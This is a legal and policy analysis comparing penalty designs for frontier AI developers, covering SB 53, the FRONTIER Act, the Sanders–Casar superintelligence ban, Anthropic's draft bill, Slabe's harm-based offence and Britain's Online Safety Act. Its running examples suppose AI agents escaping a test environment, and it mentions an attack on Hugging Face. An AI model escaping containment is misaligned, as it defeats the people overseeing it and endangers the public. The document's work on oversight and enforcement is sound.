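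### Penalising the cover-up

A regulator can punish a developer for an incident, for hiding it, or for both. Under SB 53, these are separate violations with the same $1 million maximum penalty, so hiding an incident can cost a developer less than reporting it.

Suppose a developer ignored its own framework and an escape resulted, and that the Attorney General would always seek the maximum penalty. If the developer reports the escape, it pays $1 million for breaking its framework. If it hides the escape and has a 20% chance of being found out, it risks $2 million for the breach and the missing report, an average of $400,000. Counting only these penalties, it would pay less on average by staying silent.

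Legislators could reverse that result by raising the maximum penalty for concealment to more than $4 million, or by reducing the penalty for a self-reported breach to less than $400,000. Under the present law, a developer that had followed its framework when the agents escaped would owe nothing for reporting the escape and $200,000 on average for hiding it. The law therefore encourages developers to report an escape if they followed their frameworks, but to hide it if they didn't.

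An engineer who could go to prison for causing an incident will be reluctant to tell anyone about it. The threat of prison for hiding an incident falls mainly on the executive who decides whether to inform the regulator, and it encourages reporting as long as engineers can speak safely.

Existing criminal law covers only some cover-ups. Sullivan was vulnerable to prosecution because the FTC was already investigating Uber. A developer that fails to send California a report doesn't commit a crime under SB 53. Before making deliberate concealment an offence, legislators would have to define reportable incidents much more clearly. Otherwise, an executive could face prison for interpreting the definition the same way California's emergency office did.

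## How do current proposals combine civil and criminal penalties?

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and, if it fails, move to a warning, then a civil penalty, then prosecution, and finally suspend or cancel the company's licence. The regulator eases off once the company cooperates. It needs this range of penalties because small fines alone can't control a determined offender, and a regulator that can only close companies down will rarely dare to do so.

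Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because the regulator should settle most cases at the bottom. Knowing about the harsh sanctions at the top gives a company a reason to take a warning at the bottom seriously.

Escalation suits some AI breaches better than others. If a developer keeps filing reports late, the regulator has time to issue a warning before imposing a fine. If a developer is running a model that might help cause a catastrophe, the regulator needs the power to issue an order without first warning or fining the developer.

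The main American proposals differ most in what turns a civil matter into a crime. The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to disobey an order, the Sanders–Casar bill to build something prohibited, and Darryl Slabe's proposal to fail to prevent harm.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closest to a pyramid. Its text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, sets these maximum sanctions.

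| What the developer does | Civil penalty | Crime under the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Operates a frontier model without a current registration | $10,000 a day | No |
| Breaks its framework, or a duty on reporting, audits or outside assessment | $1 million per violation per day | No |
| Disobeys an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | Yes, if wilful: up to 10 years in prison, a fine of $1 million per violation, or both |

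Penalizing each day of delay separately gives a developer that has missed a reporting deadline a reason to hurry. If it reports an incident 10 days late, it risks a penalty of up to $10 million, and waiting another day adds up to $1 million. But a developer that has hidden an incident for 100 days would risk up to $100 million by confessing, so it may prefer to stay silent unless the government reduces the penalty for developers that confess.

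The daily penalty is still too small to deter the developer in the running example, unless the developer broke several duties at once. The government could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to obey the law. A developer that ignored it would be in contempt of court, so the bill has a step between a daily penalty and an emergency order.

State attorneys general who opt in could also enforce the reporting and assessment duties. This would reduce the risk that a breach goes unaddressed because one official ignores it. In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this restriction.

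The bill is more lenient towards the independent verification organisations that assess the largest developers. An assessor that knowingly misrepresents its findings can lose its licence but faces no civil penalty under the bill. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Assessors might refuse the work without some protection, but this much gives careless assessors less reason to improve.

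### Why an order makes wilfulness easier to prove

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

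A developer accused of breaking its framework can argue that the wording was ambiguous, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. An emergency order is harder to dispute on those grounds because it must name the developer and the model, describe the dangerous activity, list the restrictions and set a timetable for compliance. It takes effect when the government delivers it to the developer. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

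With proof that the order was delivered and logs showing that the model kept running, a prosecutor would have most of a case against the company. Proving what each person knew would be harder. If the order reached the legal department on a Friday and an engineer who hadn't heard about it kept the model running all weekend, the engineer would not have disobeyed it wilfully. But an executive who read the order and told the engineer to carry on would be guilty, because the offence covers anyone who wilfully directs a violation. Legislators could make such cases easier to prove by requiring the chief executive to acknowledge each order in writing.

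A developer that used a model for 21 days in defiance of an order could also owe $210 million in civil penalties, so a $50 million gain wouldn't be worth it if the chance of paying were above about 24%. Officials who have just issued an order will be watching for disobedience.

Developers can object that the bill threatens prison before a judge has reviewed the order. A developer can ask the Commerce Department for a quick hearing, but no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. The Supreme Court allowed a fairly similar system in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), when it upheld the convictions of meat sellers who couldn't challenge wartime price limits at their criminal trials. However, those sellers could have challenged the limits in a special court beforehand. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days would answer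 most of the developers' objection.

A more serious weakness is that nothing becomes a crime under the bill until the Secretary acts. If the Secretary, a political appointee, doesn't notice the danger or prefers not to offend a large developer, the company can knowingly run a dangerous model and risk only civil penalties. State attorneys general can't issue emergency orders or enforce them.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

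The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who violate or try to get around these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution.

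The summary doesn't specify the mental state required for conviction. If recklessness is enough, as Tom's Guide reported, a prosecutor would have to prove only that an executive was aware of a serious risk that a model was superintelligent, not that the executive knew it was.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and says none of the companies has done enough to honour its pledge. The bill would therefore replace those pledges with a legal ban and penalties similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This approach makes sense if a single model could destroy humanity, because no fine could match the harm and an offence that applied only after harm occurred would come too late.

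The crime is difficult to define. In the sponsors' September summary, superintelligence included a system that could match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could arguably have covered models already on sale. The introduced bill is narrower and covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A developer may still not know whether a model meets this definition until it has trained and tested it. Definition is easier in nuclear law because inspectors can measure enriched uranium.

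Dissolving a company is also hard to undo. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing the investigation into Enron, an energy company it had audited. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge hadn't required the jury to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then almost all of its 28,000 American employees had left. Dissolving an AI developer would raise a further problem, because its creditors might want to sell its model weights. The sponsors' summary provides for destroying superintelligent systems but doesn't cover a dissolved company's other models.

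Ayres and Braithwaite's argument also applies here. A regulator might well use these penalties if it had clear evidence of a secret superintelligence project, but it would probably hesitate to use them against a developer that had misread a rule about the pause. The summary includes no milder penalties for such a case.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic began showing lawmakers a draft bill in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill's danger threshold is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington, D.C. to suspend a model. No other federal official could suspend development or use. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of an assessment.

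Press reports on the draft don't describe any fines or prison terms, but a developer that defied the judge would still be in contempt, which can be civil or criminal. In civil contempt, the judge presses the company to obey, often with a fine that grows each day until it complies, and doesn't have to find that the company disobeyed on purpose. Criminal contempt can punish past disobedience with a fine or prison, but it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the disobedience was wilful. Anthropic's design could therefore punish disobedience quite severely without creating a new crime.

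The case for involving a judge is that officials could misuse the power to stop a model. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. A court hearing would give a developer an independent check on such a decision. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so a hearing needn't be slow, but the judge would have to assess technical evidence very quickly.

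The draft looks weaker on everyday breaches, such as late or false reports. It would override certain state laws, including California's SB 53, so if it contains no penalties for such reports, a developer could pay less for them than it does under SB 53. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Failing to prevent harm

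Slabe proposes a crime based on harm, modelled on a British offence. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, prosecutors must prove that an employee or someone else associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

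Slabe proposes an offence in which harm by an AI system takes the place of the employee's fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that the system caused harm above a threshold and that the company developed and deployed it. Using the system inside the company would count as deployment, so the offence could cover a failed test as well as a public release. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

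Slabe would require the developer to show that its precautions were more likely than not reasonable, because the developer holds the evidence. If AI agents escaped from a test environment and caused serious damage, and the evidence on the precautions was evenly balanced, the developer would lose under this rule, even though the prosecution would have failed if it had to prove carelessness.

The burden of proof also gives developers a reason to keep records. Monitoring can increase a company's fines by creating evidence against it, but a developer without logs would struggle to prove that it had been careful. This incentive is probably the proposal's best feature. The burden also seems compatible with American law, since the Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that a state can make a defendant prove a defence as long as prosecutors prove every element of the crime. Slabe points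 out that Congress has already made it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, a failure central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024.

As long as experts disagree about which precautions work, even a lab that takes safety seriously could be convicted, because a jury would judge its precautions after seeing what went wrong. Slabe's claim that such a lab "would have little to worry about" is therefore too optimistic. A British case under an older offence, failing to prevent bribery, shows the risk. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, discovered bribes, reported itself and argued that its procedures had been adequate for its size. A jury convicted it anyway in 2018. The company was dormant by then and received no punishment, but the case gave other companies little encouragement to report themselves.

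Choosing the threshold is difficult too. If legislators set it low enough to include the attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage, prosecutors could also pursue fairly ordinary software failures. If they set it close to catastrophe, the offence would exclude the near misses that worry Slabe. A threshold based on the kind of harm, such as a serious intrusion into another company's systems, might work better than one based on cost.

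### Fines and named managers in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social media, search engines and pornography sites, links company fines to crimes by managers. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $2 billion, more than three times the EU's maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models with the same turnover.

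Failing to keep users safe isn't itself one of the Act's crimes for managers. Criminal liability depends mainly on how the company deals with Ofcom:

- **Information:** Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who is responsible for answering its questions. If the company commits an information offence, such as knowingly giving a false answer, that manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The more serious offences carry up to two years in prison.
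- **Disobedience:** if Ofcom finds that a company has broken certain child-safety duties and orders it to fix the problem, ignoring the decision without a reasonable excuse is a crime. Officers who consented to the offence, or whose neglect led to it, can also face up to two years in prison.

In January 2023, dozens of Conservative MPs pushed for prison sentences for managers who broke the child-safety duties. Tying the offence to an Ofcom decision was less severe, but it means managers know exactly what they have to do before they risk prison.

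An AI law could copy the information offence fairly easily. In the earlier network filter example, a named executive could no longer defend a false statement by saying nobody had told him the filter was off. He would have to show what he did to find out. This would fill the gap in the FRONTIER Act, which makes no individual responsible for the truth of a developer's reports.

It is too early to know how well the British offences work. By the end of 2025 Ofcom had fined several smaller companies, but no senior manager was known to have faced charges. Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its demands for information. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in the United States. Prison is not much of a threat to managers who never come to Britain, but it would be a more credible threat to those at an AI developer with a large London office.

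### Three breaches under each design

The table applies each design to three breaches. In the first, a developer reports a loss of control 10 days late. In the second, it tells the regulator it ran a biological-weapons test that it knows it skipped. In the third, it keeps using a model internally for 21 days after an order to stop. None of the breaches causes harm.

| Design | Late report | Knowingly false statement | Use despite an order |
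|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $210 million; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No penalty in the summary | Up to 20 years and dissolution, if the lie was an attempt to get around the ban or pause | Up to 20 years and dissolution, if the ban or pause covered the model |
| Anthropic's draft | No penalty reported | No penalty reported | Contempt of court |
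| Slabe's offence | Not a crime; he would leave it to civil regulators | Not this crime without harm | Not this crime without harm |
| A law like the Online Safety Act | Fine of up to 10% of revenue; possible offence if the report answers a formal demand | The same fine; up to two years for those responsible | The same fine; up to two years if the order concerns a duty that carries criminal liability |

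The false statement is legally riskier for an American developer than the table suggests. Section 1001, the general law against lying to federal officials, would apply under any of the federal proposals and carries up to five years in prison. A federal bill that doesn't mention prison can therefore still increase the criminal risk of lying by requiring developers to answer specific questions. The FRONTIER Act would do this by requiring the largest developers to report to the Commerce Department after every assessment.

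The FRONTIER Act's criminal fine looks oddly small beside its civil penalty. The bill counts each day of a violation separately for civil penalties but has no such rule for the crime, so a company convicted of one violation would face a fine of $1 million under the bill itself. A general federal rule allowing a fine of twice the offender's gain could raise this to $100 million in the running example. Even so, the criminal provision mainly adds prison for individuals.

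The offence Slabe proposes would not punish any of the three breaches by themselves, because it requires harm. If harm followed, the breaches would make a conviction more likely, since a developer that had lied about a test or ignored an order could hardly prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. The offence would work best alongside civil penalties for the breaches themselves.

### Running civil and criminal cases together

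The US Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same crime, but this rarely stops the government from seeking both a civil penalty and a conviction. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), a federal bank regulator had imposed penalties of $12,500 to $16,500 on three bankers over improper loans and barred them from banking. Prosecutors later charged them over much the same loans. The Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead because the earlier sanctions were civil.

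Under *Hudson*, a court first asks whether the legislature meant the penalty to be civil. If so, the court will treat it as criminal only on "the clearest proof" that it is too punitive to count as civil. The FRONTIER Act calls its $10 million daily penalty civil, so a developer that paid it could probably still be prosecuted for the same disobedience. The developer could separately argue that the total penalty was an unconstitutionally excessive fine.

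Evidence gathered in a civil case can cause problems in a later prosecution. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a company's officer answered written questions in a civil case, and prosecutors later used the answers to help convict him. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, partly because he could have refused to answer. But it suggested that the result might have been different if the government had brought the civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution, or had failed to warn him that it was planning one. A regulator that expects a prosecution should therefore have a separate reason of its own for every question it asks.

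European law protects individuals more strongly. When inspectors investigated a takeover by the drinks company Guinness, they legally compelled its chief executive, Ernest Saunders, to answer their questions, and prosecutors later read his answers to the jury. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1996 that using the answers this way had made his trial unfair. If a European AI regulator forces an engineer to explain who switched off a safeguard, prosecutors may need to prove their case against that engineer without using the explanation.

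Executives facing both civil and criminal cases often ask the civil court to wait, so that they don't have to choose between defending themselves and staying silent. Prosecutors may want a delay too, because a defendant can use a civil case to learn about their evidence. The safest approach is for the government to immediately get an order restricting the dangerous model, and delay its claim for money until the criminal trial is over.

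Finishing the criminal case first also helps the regulator because a convicted defendant usually can't dispute the same facts in the civil case. If the jury acquits, the regulator can still win under the civil case's lower standard of proof, as Richard Scrushy's opponents did after his acquittal in the HealthSouth case.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of these American proposals is law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

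The bill may change considerably. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was already trying to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Lau and colleagues write that Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Her version would:

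- override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one
- require developers to report more incidents
- add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement

These reported changes would affect enforcement, although none concerns the size of the penalties. More reporting duties would mean more ways to incur the daily penalty, and a state that wanted harsher sanctions might be able to keep them.

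Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it, but it faces "long odds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). No member of Congress is known to have introduced Anthropic's draft. Slabe's offence is a proposal in an article, although the Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents has a similar aim.

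Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models and sees some Republican interest, but considers the timing uncertain because President Trump can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
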